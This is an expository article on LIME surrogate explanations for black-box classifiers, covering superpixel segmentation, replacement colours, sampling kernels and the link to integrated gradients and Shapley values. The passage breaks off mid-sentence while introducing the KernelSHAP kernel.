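# Local surrogate explanations of black-box classifiers and the limits of what they can express

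## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation accounts for one decision by a machine-learning model that is too complicated or too closely guarded to inspect directly. An analyst alters the input many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a much simpler model, the surrogate, to those records. The analyst then reads the explanation off the surrogate, which is called local because it only has to imitate the original model near that one input. The standard method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues, reports that 21,343 papers cite the 2016 paper.

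LIME works on text, tables and images. It is easiest to understand with images, because the explanation is a coloured map laid over the picture.

### One prediction of a black box

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers output a number for each class, which users read as a probability. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* (2025) includes an example from Verena Haunschmid, who wrote its pages on images. She gave a photograph of home-baked bread in a bowl to Inception V3, an image network from Google. The network ranked "Bagel" first at 0.77 and "Strawberry" second at 0.04. The bread had no holes in the middle, so these were not bagels, and users cannot tell from the two numbers what in the picture caused the mistake.

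A black-box classifier is one that people can query for outputs but whose inner workings play no part in the analysis. Often those workings are hard to understand. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use the term for deep learning systems whose millions of parameters are hard to interpret in a clinic. In other cases the owner keeps the model secret. An analyst may also choose to ignore the workings, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, because a method that needs only inputs and outputs applies to any classifier, including future ones, and lets a user compare two very different classifiers on the same terms.

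One reason to explain a single prediction rather than the whole model is that individual predictions affect people's lives. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, the customer has a right to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy that right. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is similar to altering a model's input and observing its output.

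Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a model that predicts flu and an explanation that lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues apply LIME to a real dataset. For one patient whom their model rated at low risk of heart disease, LIME gave a weight of −0.13 to the absence of chest pain during exercise and +0.19 to a flat segment in the electrocardiogram. The flat segment raised the predicted risk.

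Surrogates are also kept local because a model simple enough for a person to read will usually approximate a complex classifier poorly overall, but may approximate it well near a single input. The features that matter near that input may not be the ones that matter in general. Looking at single cases can also expose a bad rule. To demonstrate this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf, and the explanation of that mistake highlighted the background.

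### Parts, masks and attributions

A network receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, but LIME explains the prediction in terms of superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that it treats as single units. Explaining the prediction pixel by pixel would be hopeless, because changing one pixel hardly affects the output and no reader could take in thousands of scores. For text, LIME uses words as the units.

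A mask is a string of zeros and ones with one digit per part. A 1 keeps the part and a 0 replaces it. For a picture in five parts, the mask 11111 stands for the original and 11011 for a version with the third part replaced. An image classifier needs a complete image, so a "removed" part always has to be painted over, for example with a flat grey or the average colour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on scanned documents, calls this replacement the reference colour.

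The surrogate is usually a weighted sum. Given a mask, it adds up the weights of the parts that the mask keeps, and the total is its estimate of the classifier's output. Each weight is the attribution of its part, a single number for how much that part counts for or against the class in question.

Molnar gives an example from text that is small enough to follow by eye. The classifier detects spam, and the input is a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". Five altered versions, each with one or more words missing, produce these outputs:

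| Words kept | Spam probability |
|---|---|
| For, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, my, ;) | 0.17 |
| For, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 |
| For, Song, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 |

The output is high whenever "channel!" is present and low otherwise, so LIME gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives "visit" and the smiley zero weight. For a harmless comment from the same collection, every weight is zero because removing any word leaves the predicted class unchanged.

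How much to trust these weights depends on the surrogate's fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. The choice of inputs matters because a surrogate can have high fidelity on pictures with one part missing but low fidelity on pictures with half the parts missing. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that predict how authentic an image seems to people, states that a surrogate's coefficients do not count as explanations if the surrogate approximates the network poorly.

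### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues put the whole idea into one line:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and ξ(x) is the explanation. The function f gives the classifier's probability for one chosen class; to explain several classes, the analyst runs the method once for each. A candidate surrogate g takes a mask and returns a number, and G is the family of surrogates the analyst will consider. πₓ measures how near an altered input is to x. The loss L measures how badly g matches the outputs of f, with errors near x counting for more. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. "Argmin" selects the g that makes the total smallest.

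Lowering one term tends to raise the other. A surrogate with a weight for each of several hundred superpixels may follow the classifier closely but be too complex for anyone to use. In practice, the user first sets the maximum number of parts that may have a weight, usually written K. As Molnar notes, LIME then minimises only the loss.

The form of the explanation depends on G, the class of models it is chosen from. The formula allows decision trees and lists of rules, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose sparse linear models, which are weighted sums in which most weights are zero, and "a LIME explanation" nearly always means one of these. They acknowledged that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful weighted sum. The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can express. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example,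 no list of present and absent superpixels can explain the label, however well the linear model is fitted, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### The procedure in four steps

1. Divide the input into parts.
2. Alter it: draw many masks, usually at random, and build the version of the input that belongs to each.
3. Query the classifier with every altered version and record the output for the class in question.
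4. Fit the surrogate to the pairs of masks and outputs, giving more weight to versions that stay close to the original.

The first three steps produce a table like the one for the YouTube comment, only longer. In the fourth, the surrogate works only on the masks, not the pixels. Knab and colleagues combine querying and fitting into one step and count displaying the result as a separate step. There is some reason for this, because most users see only the display. Image explanations conventionally show parts that raise the probability of the class in green and parts that lower it in red, often including only the strongest few.

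In one of the original illustrations, Inception assigned a photograph probabilities of 0.32 for electric guitar, 0.24 for acoustic guitar and 0.21 for Labrador. Each class gets its own map. The guitar was acoustic, and the map for "electric guitar" highlights the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

The procedure is still in regular use after ten years, especially in medical imaging. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* (2026) divides each skin photograph into 50 superpixels, queries the classifier with 2,000 altered versions and colours the most influential superpixels green. The green mostly covers the lesion and leaves out the background, which the paper takes as confirmation that the classifier attends to the right features. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because green over a lesion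 is good evidence of where the classifier gets its information but doesn't show whether it relied on colour, outline or texture.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) summarises international supervisory guidance under which insurers might deploy complex AI systems only together with tools such as LIME or Shapley values. Under the same guidance, insurers should also recognise the limits of these techniques. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, and KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME, estimates them by a similar fit.

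### Two squares on a red ground

An image from Rabold, Deininger and colleagues' *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) is enough to show one of those limits. It is 32 by 32 pixels, divided into an 8 by 8 grid. One cell is green, one is blue and the rest are red. The researchers trained a small neural network on thousands of such images to determine whether the green cell is left of the blue one.

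The cells are natural superpixels, so a mask for this picture has 64 digits. The left diagram below shows one such image, with dots for the red ground. The right diagram is a sketch of the map LIME would give, with the three strongest cells marked.

```
      image                  LIME map

. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
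. . G . . B . .          . . + . . + . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . + . . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .          . . . . . . . .
```

Two of the three marked cells are on the squares. The third is on a piece of the ground, because the explanation had to mark three. Rabold and colleagues deliberately asked for three cells, even though they knew that two would stand out. For most pictures the right number isn't known beforehand, and they advise overestimating it.

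This correctly shows where to look but leaves the rule ambiguous. A network that outputs yes whenever a green and a blue square are both present, in any arrangement, should depend on exactly these two cells, and so should a network that outputs yes only when green is left of blue. Both rules give yes for this picture, but if the squares trade places, the first still gives yes and the second gives no. The output of Rabold and colleagues' network clearly depends on the arrangement, since it was 89.83% for one image that fits the relation and 0.28% for one that breaks it.

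"Green left of blue" is a relational concept, a class that depends on how parts are arranged and not just on which parts are present. Such concepts are also common in realistic images. Three windows side by side suggest a house, while three stacked vertically suggest a tower, and a map that marks three windows fits both. Rabold and colleagues argue that highlighting cannot in general distinguish a relation from the mere presence of its parts. Their argument concerns what a reader can learn from coloured patches. The map displays the surrogate's weights, which summarise the classifier's outputs on a particular set of altered images. The distinction could therefore be lost in the map, in the weighted sum, or earlier, in the choice of alterations.

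## Dividing the image into parts and choosing what replaces them

Before the first query to the classifier, the image must be divided into parts, and something must be chosen to fill each part that the mask switches off. LIME's software has a default for both choices, so many users never make either one knowingly. Yet either choice can change which parts get large weights, even for the same classifier and photograph.

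### How the common algorithms draw borders

By default, LIME divides images with an algorithm called quickshift. It treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and estimates the density of points around each one. It then links each point to a nearby point where the density is higher, forming chains that end at local peaks in density. Pixels whose chains end at the same peak form one patch. Users cannot set the number of patches directly, but they can get fewer and larger patches by raising either the kernel size, which is the width of the area over which the algorithm measures density, or the maximum distance, which is the longest link it allows.

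Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe three alternatives. The most common is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), which lets the user request k patches. For an image of N pixels it places k centres on an even grid with spacing S = √(N/k). A 299 by 299 image and 50 patches give a spacing of about 42 pixels. SLIC nudges each centre off any edge it landed on and assigns every pixel to the nearest centre in its vicinity. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

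D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is a setting called compactness. Suppose a pixel lies 0.5 S from one centre but differs from it by 20 in colour, and lies 0.9 S from a second centre whose colour it matches exactly. With m = 10 the combined distances are 20.6 and 9, so the pixel joins the second centre. With m = 40 they are 28.3 and 36, so it joins the first, which is nearer in the image. Raising m therefore changes the patches from ragged shapes that follow colour edges to nearly square ones that may cut across them.

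Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own patch and merges neighbouring patches when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. Raising the scale setting makes it merge more readily, and a minimum-size setting merges very small patches into their neighbours. The user can't directly control the number of patches, and their sizes and shapes vary a lot. Compact watershed treats the image as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges. Water rises from a set of starting points, called markers, and each marker's basin becomes a patch. The number of markers sets the number of patches, and a compactness setting keeps each basin close to its marker, which makes the shapes more even.

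A regular grid divides the image into exactly the number of rectangles the user requests and places their borders without regard to the image's content.

### Malaria cells and tobacco leaves

Schallner and colleagues compared four of these algorithms inside LIME. They trained a network on a collection of 26,758 microscope images, half of them showing blood cells infected with malaria, and it classified 96.4% of the test images correctly. From the test images they picked 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, and kept the 85 that the network recognised as infected. They marked the relevant area in each image by hand and compared it with the patch LIME weighted most heavily. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means a perfect match.

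| Algorithm | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The researchers had tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this score. Tuning alone closed about four fifths of the gap between default quickshift and the best-scoring algorithm, so the settings seem to have mattered more than the algorithm. Explanations also score higher when they agree with a person about where the parasite is. If the network had relied on something else in the image, a correct explanation would have scored badly.

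The second case study was meant to cover tobacco plants under stress, but only 81 of its 700 images showed stressed plants. The network reached 91% accuracy in training but 50% on test images, and the researchers stopped there because it makes no sense to explain a classifier that has learned so little. Since they had results for only one kind of image, they don't recommend compact watershed in general. This algorithm divides a picture into small, even patches, which suits images of a small parasite in a cell. Where the relevant features are large and uneven, they think Felzenszwalb's algorithm might do best, and they want experts in each field to check this.

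The usual superpixel algorithms do badly on scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares quickshift and SLIC with boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text. One of its measures, insertion, starts from a fully masked image, restores the parts from most to least important, and averages the classifier's probability along the way. A high score means that the parts ranked most important drive the output. The text boxes scored 0.76, SLIC 0.37 and quickshift 0.08. Even a plain four-by-four grid, at 0.59, beat both superpixel methods.

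### Parts drawn by hand

An algorithm that groups pixels by colour has no information about which objects a picture contains. In *LIMEcraft*, Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) let the user supply this information by drawing or uploading an outline of an object. A clustering algorithm then divides the inside and the outside separately, into as many patches as the user wants in each, so no patch crosses the outline. In one of their examples, LIME had split a skin lesion into only two parts while cutting the surrounding skin into much smaller ones. The outline let them use smaller patches where the detail was useful.

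The LIMEcraft paper tested robustness by adding noise to ten images of handwritten digits and measuring how much the maps changed. Under strong noise, LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's. The test partly guaranteed this result, because the hand-drawn outline stayed fixed while the automatic borders shifted, but it does show that shifting borders cause some of LIME's instability. Twenty people who tried both tools rated LIMEcraft higher on every question and particularly liked choosing their own parts, but they disagreed on whether they would use it again.

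The tool also lets users recolour, reshape or move the outlined part. Recolouring one mole changed a skin classifier's prediction from "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole) at 55% to "benign keratosis" at 99.8%. A map of locations cannot show this dependence on colour. The method's weak point is that it relies on the user to outline the right parts, and Hryniewska and colleagues note that someone who fails to notice a lesion will not outline it.

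### Parts from large segmentation models

Segment Anything (SAM), a large model from Meta, outlines the objects in almost any photograph and the components of those objects. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses these outlines as the parts and scores them with Shapley values. On photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, this method got an insertion score of 83.4 out of 100, against 76.6 for LIME with ordinary superpixels. For each of 200 images, three of six graduate students also chose the most understandable of eight explanations. At least two of the three agreed on 184 images, and they preferred the new method on 137 of those.

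The parts account for only some of the insertion score, however. Sun and colleagues also replaced LIME's weighted sum with a small network that reuses the classifier's last layer. In a separate test, they kept the SAM parts but went back to a linear surrogate, and the score fell from 81.8 to 78.1. Reusing a layer requires access to the classifier's internals, so the method does not work on a true black box.

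*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which keeps the ordinary weighted sum and changes only the parts, making it a cleaner test of how the choice of parts affects the explanation. SAM outlines both a car and its door, so the method arranges these overlapping outlines in a tree. It drops outlines smaller than 500 pixels, assigns any uncovered area to the nearest part and runs LIME on the top level of the tree. If the user wants more detail, it splits the most important parts into their components and runs LIME again.

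The researchers compared SAM with the four older algorithms on 100 images, setting the older ones to produce about as many parts as SAM, which averaged 21. Hiding the highlighted parts changed the classifier's answer for 72 images with SAM and for 33 to 44 with the others. SAM's highlighted areas were somewhat larger, which accounts for some of the difference. But showing only the highlighted parts preserved the answer for 77 images with SAM and 79 with compact watershed. When the researchers removed parts one at a time in order of importance, plain LIME did better with SLIC than with SAM.

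DSEG-LIME's clearest advantage was in human ratings, where 87 participants gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the runner-up, Felzenszwalb. People's preference for explanations made of whole objects is a reason to show them such explanations, but it isn't evidence that the classifier works with whole objects. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that what people prefer and what the classifier uses can differ. SAM can also fail to divide an image at all. Given a hermit crab on sand of a similar colour, it returned the entire image as one part, which left LIME nothing to compare, while SLIC did divide the image into patches.

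*SAM 3* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes a newer segmentation model that takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. An analyst could use it to get all the wheels in a picture as separate parts. As with hand-drawn outlines, though, the analyst has to choose the parts, and is unlikely to enter "snow" when investigating why a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf. Other recent work keeps the automatic outlines. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) uses parts from Segment Anything to find concepts that a network uses. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which adapts LIME to a detector for conservation monitoring, discards very small and black segments because they led to spurious explanations.

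### What goes in place of a removed part

By default, LIME fills a removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. The user can choose a fixed colour instead, usually black or grey. Other methods that alter images use random noise or blur, which removes fine texture but keeps rough colours and large shapes. The most elaborate option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content.

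Because a removed part is always painted over, LIME in effect compares it with its replacement, and the weight depends on what that replacement is. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed this exactly for the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel value x_u by a fixed coefficient λ_u and adds up the results. Call the replacement value of that pixel r_u. If the mask keeps part j, the part contributes the sum of λ_u x_u over its pixels, and if the mask removes it, the sum of λ_u r_u. Switching the part on therefore always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the rest of the mask says, and that amount is the weight that LIME finds when it draws enough masks:

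β_j = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in part j

The example is a grey-scale picture with three parts of two pixels each, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The last three columns give each part's weight under three replacements.

| Part | Pixel values | Coefficients | Black (0) | Mid-grey (0.5) | Part's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5 | 3, 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8 | 3, 3 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
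| C | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 | −4.0 | 0 |

For part A against grey, for example, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 1.2. The classifier is most sensitive to part C, which has the largest coefficients. But C is already black, so painting it black changes nothing and its weight is zero. Against grey, C has the largest weight in magnitude, and the weight is negative because C's darkness lowers the output. The default replacement, the part's mean colour, is worse still for this classifier. Part B has an even colour, so its mean is identical to the original and its weight is zero. The mean colour also gives a weight of exactly zero whenever the coefficients within a part are all equal, however large they are and whatever the part contains.

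Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the formula on an image of a handwritten digit. Their linear classifier had its highest coefficients in the lower right corner, where the image was black, and LIME gave that corner a weight of zero when black was the replacement. The reasoning largely carries over to real networks, which are not linear. If a part looks like its replacement, the altered images with and without it are nearly the same, so the classifier has almost no difference to respond to.

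In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained why a network labelled a photograph "band-aid". They tried eight fixed replacements, including black, the average of the whole image and the average colour of the neighbouring patches. The plaster came out as the most important part with inpainting, but with none of the eight fixed replacements. They attribute this to similar colours and to the outline of the patch, which can reveal what was there. A guitar painted over in flat grey, for example, is still recognisable by its shape. Object-shaped parts make this problem worse, because the more closely the outline fits the object, the more recognisable the silhouette is.

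### Altered images unlike anything in training

A network trained on photographs has not been trained on images in which half the patches are flat grey, so its training does not determine what it should output for them. When the probability falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar patches. A part's weight in the surrogate does not distinguish between these causes. The replacement can even add evidence. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, as in the husky example, filling removed parts with white adds areas that it treats as snow.

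Inpainting should help because the altered images look like photographs. Lindl and colleagues measured how much with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from real and altered images. Lower values mean a closer match. Across 50,000 altered images, the default mean colour scored 30.5, while LaMa, a recent inpainting model, scored 6.7. DeepFill, an older inpainting model that earlier work had combined with LIME, scored 56.5, so its images were less realistic than those filled with the mean colour.

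A good inpainter may put the removed object back. Superpixel borders rarely follow an object exactly, and in a photograph of rose hips, thin slivers of red remained around the removed patch. LaMa used these slivers to redraw the rose hips. When the removed area was widened by 8 pixels to hide the slivers, LaMa painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Even without slivers, an inpainter will replace a patch of sky surrounded by sky with more sky. The patch then resembles its replacement, so its weight goes to zero for the same reason the black corner's did.

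The measured benefit is modest. Lindl and colleagues scored explanations by how confidently the network still recognises the class in a tight crop around the highlighted area, with lower scores being better. Over 100 images, LaMa with a margin of 3 pixels averaged −1.82 and ordinary LIME −1.63, but scores for individual images varied far more than this difference. Each explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 for ordinary LIME. Repeated runs also agreed slightly less, probably because how LaMa fills one gap depends on which other parts are missing. This dependence also means that r_u in the formula is no longer a fixed number.

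### The same choices for text and tables

In a text, removing a word deletes it wherever it occurs, so "not" in the first sentence and "not" in the last share one weight. The deleted word needs no replacement, though the shortened text may be as unlike normal writing as a half-grey photograph is unlike a normal one. For tables, LIME usually cuts each numerical column into ranges, such as quarters of the data. A 1 in the mask means that the value stays in its original range, and a 0 means that it is drawn from another range. The cut points therefore divide a column into parts as superpixel borders divide an image. If a loan model has a threshold at an income of €30,000 and the range runs from €25,000 to €40,000, the explanation groups together applicants whom the model treats differently.

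### How bad choices show

When a border splits an object, the pieces share its weight, so several neighbouring patches receive middling weights. Knab and colleagues ran LIME eight times with each segmentation on a photograph of a gorilla. SAM made the animal a single part, which had clearly the highest weight. With the older algorithms, LIME also highlighted the gorilla, but less distinctly and with weights that varied much more from run to run. A simple way to test whether a split caused the middling weights is to merge the pieces by hand and run LIME again.

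A part that holds object and background together is harder to spot, because the map may show nothing unusual. The document classifier in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* partly relied on small printed identification codes that happened to differ between document types. When the pages were divided into text boxes, the code was the most important part on 15 of 60 sampled pages. SLIC merged the codes with the blank paper around them, and the part containing the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39. Someone auditing the classifier with SLIC would probably have missed its reliance on the codes.

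The most general warning sign is a map that changes with the segmentation. An analyst can run LIME with two segmentation algorithms, or with one algorithm at two settings, and check whether both maps highlight the same objects. If they don't, at least one map reflects the segment borders more than the classifier. Agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because both runs normally use the same kind of replacement. A plaster that barely changes when it is replaced with its own average colour will be missing from both maps.

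## Sampling, weighting and fitting the linear surrogate

The parts and their replacements determine which altered images are possible. A picture divided into 50 parts has 2⁵⁰ of them, about a quadrillion, which is too many to try. LIME then samples these images, assigns each a weight, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. Each step has settings, and for most classifiers the attributions depend on them.

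### What the image software does by default

For each mask, the image version of LIME independently keeps or replaces each part of the picture with equal probability. According to LIME's documentation, the default is 1,000 masks, so explaining one picture takes 1,000 queries. Each query returns the probabilities for all classes, so the same queries can be used to explain several classes. By default, the software fits a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable classes.

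Every altered image then gets a weight that depends on how far its mask is from the original's string of ones. The software measures this with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two strings, treated as vectors. As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, for masks this depends only on how many parts are missing. If s of the d parts are missing, then

d_cos = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

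weight = exp(−d_cos² / 2ν²)

Here ν is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight of an altered image falls as it becomes less like the original. At the default of 0.25, an image has a weight of 0.98 with a tenth of its parts removed, 0.50 with half removed, and 0.02 with nine tenths removed.

The software then looks for the constant β₀ and the weights β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

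where πᵢ is the weight of the i-th altered image, yᵢ is the classifier's output for it, and zᵢⱼ is the j-th digit of its mask. The first term is the weighted squared error. The second makes this a ridge regression, which pulls all the weights towards zero and so prevents wild values when there is little data. By default λ is 1. The error term grows with the number of queries and the penalty does not, so Garreau and Mardaoui neglect the penalty in their analysis, which assumes far more queries than parts.

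The last step highlights the five parts with the largest positive weights. The surrogate gives every part a weight, because its default limit is 100,000 parts. The explanation that users see is short only because the display leaves out the other parts.

The 2016 paper describes a somewhat different method. Ribeiro and colleagues first drew a number at random and then drew that many parts to keep, so nearly complete images were about as common as half-empty ones. They measured the distance between images, not between masks. In a procedure they call K-Lasso, they limited the surrogate to K parts chosen with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refitted those K weights by ordinary least squares. Two studies that report using LIME may therefore have used different samples, distances and fits. The software's version for tables differs again and uses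 5,000 samples, Euclidean distance and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

Querying the classifier takes up most of the running time. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes in 2016, compared with a few seconds in recent tests by Lindl and colleagues.

### A worked example with three parts

Suppose that a picture has three parts and that the classifier's output for any mask is

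f = 0.10 + 0.60 z₁ + 0.25 z₂ − 0.10 z₃

Part 1 speaks strongly for the class, part 2 speaks for it less strongly and part 3 speaks against it. There are only eight possible masks:

| Mask | Parts removed | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.764 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.764 |
| 011 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.764 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.240 |
| 010 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.240 |
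| 001 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.240 |
| 000 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

Without the ridge penalty, a surrogate with the constant 0.10 and the weights 0.60, 0.25 and −0.10 reproduces every output, so its squared error is zero. No other surrogate does this, because the last row fixes the constant at 0.10 and each of the three rows above it fixes one weight: 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and 0.00 − 0.10 = −0.10. The column of weights has no influence, because an error of zero stays zero whatever multiplies it. The kernel width therefore makes no difference when the classifier's output is a weighted sum of the mask's digits.

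The ridge penalty changes this result only a little when the sample is large. A sample of 1,000 masks contains each of the eight about 125 times, and with λ = 1 and no penalty on the constant, the fit gives coefficients of 0.594, 0.247 and −0.101. If the analyst queries each mask only once, the coefficients are 0.27, 0.09 and −0.08. With so little data, the penalty shrinks the coefficients much more, and the surrogate understates the coefficient of part 1 by more than half.

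### What the weights measure when the kernel is wide

No weighted sum fits most real classifiers exactly, so the surrogate is a compromise between the rows, and the kernel affects which rows it fits best. Garreau and Mardaoui derived a general formula for the result with unlimited queries. It is long, but it becomes simple when ν is so large that every mask counts equally:

βⱼ = 2 ( E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f] )

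E[f] is the average output over all coin-flip masks, and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the average over those that keep part j. In the example, the four masks that keep part 1 have outputs of 0.85, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.775. All eight outputs average 0.475, and twice the difference is 0.60, as expected.

Half the masks keep part j and half remove it, so the overall average output lies midway between the average with the part and the average without it. The factor of 2 doubles the distance from that midpoint to give the full difference. The weight is therefore how much higher the output is on average with part j than without it, when coin flips decide which other parts are present.

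This is a reasonable measure of importance, but it isn't very local, since a typical comparison is between two images that are each missing about half their parts. The default kernel width of 0.25 does little to correct this. With 50 parts, about 97% of masks keep between 18 and 32 of them, and the weights of these masks range only from about 0.28 to 0.73. The chance that a mask removes five parts or fewer is about two in a billion, so the sample will almost certainly contain no images close to the original for the kernel to favour.

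Some software uses a kernel so wide that the explanation is no longer local, perhaps without its users noticing. The explanation library DIANNA has a wrapper around LIME, *lime_image*, that sets the kernel width to 25 and draws 5,000 masks. At that width, even a mask that removes every part of the image has a weight of 0.999, so the wide-kernel formula describes the result almost exactly.

Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that the attributions converge to fixed values as the number of queries grows. The number of queries their proof requires is not a practical guide because it grows with the seventh power of the number of parts and with e^(4/ν²), which is e⁶⁴ at the default width. A more useful result is that explanations are linear in the model's output. If a classifier averages the outputs of two networks, its LIME weights are the average of the two networks' LIME weights, apart from sampling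 noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty.

### The link to integrated gradients

The formula βⱼ = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u) requires a fixed coefficient λ_u for every pixel, but a neural network has no such coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced them with the network's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals.

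A gradient at the original image alone is a poor substitute, because the output of a very confident network may barely respond to small changes there. They therefore averaged the gradient along a straight path from the fully replaced image r to the original x:

βⱼ ≈ Σ (x_u − r_u) × (average of ∂f/∂x_u along the path), summed over the pixels u in part j

The term inside the sum is the integrated gradient of pixel u, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 as a separate explanation method. If the network is smooth enough between the two images, LIME should roughly reproduce the sum of integrated gradients over each part.

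To test this, Garreau and Mardaoui took 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet challenge. For each image, they compared the five parts each method ranked highest, using the Jaccard coefficient, which here counts shared parts instead of shared area.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Jaccard, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 0.81 |
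| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 69% | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 90% | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 92% | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 94% | 0.35 |

A random list of five from 60 parts would score about 0.05, so even 0.35, which corresponds to between two and three shared parts out of five, is well above chance. The values of the weights differed considerably even where the lists agreed. The two methods are therefore related but not interchangeable for the kind of networks people actually want explained, and the comparison does not show which is closer to the truth.

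Integrated gradients take much less computation than LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui needed 20 gradient computations per image for integrated gradients and 1,000 queries per image for LIME. But integrated gradients require access to the network's internals and a classifier with useful gradients. The output of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, changes in steps. Its gradient is zero between the steps, so integrated gradients would be zero for every part, while LIME would still work.

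### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

LIME's kernel is a convenient choice with no theory behind it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives a kernel from stated principles. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of weighted sum to the same kind of masks, but with different weights and no penalty. The fitted coefficient for each part is its Shapley value.

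To calculate a Shapley value, start with every part replaced and switch the parts on one at a time in some order. Record how much the output changes when part j comes on. The Shapley value of part j is the average of this change over all possible orders. In symbols, with f(S) for the output when only the parts in the set S are present,

φⱼ = Σ over sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

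The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before j in a random order. In the three-part example, part 1 adds 0.60 in every order, so its Shapley value is 0.60. The three values sum to 0.75, the difference between the output for the original (0.85) and the output with every part replaced (0.10).

The kernel that produces these values gives a mask with k parts present the weight

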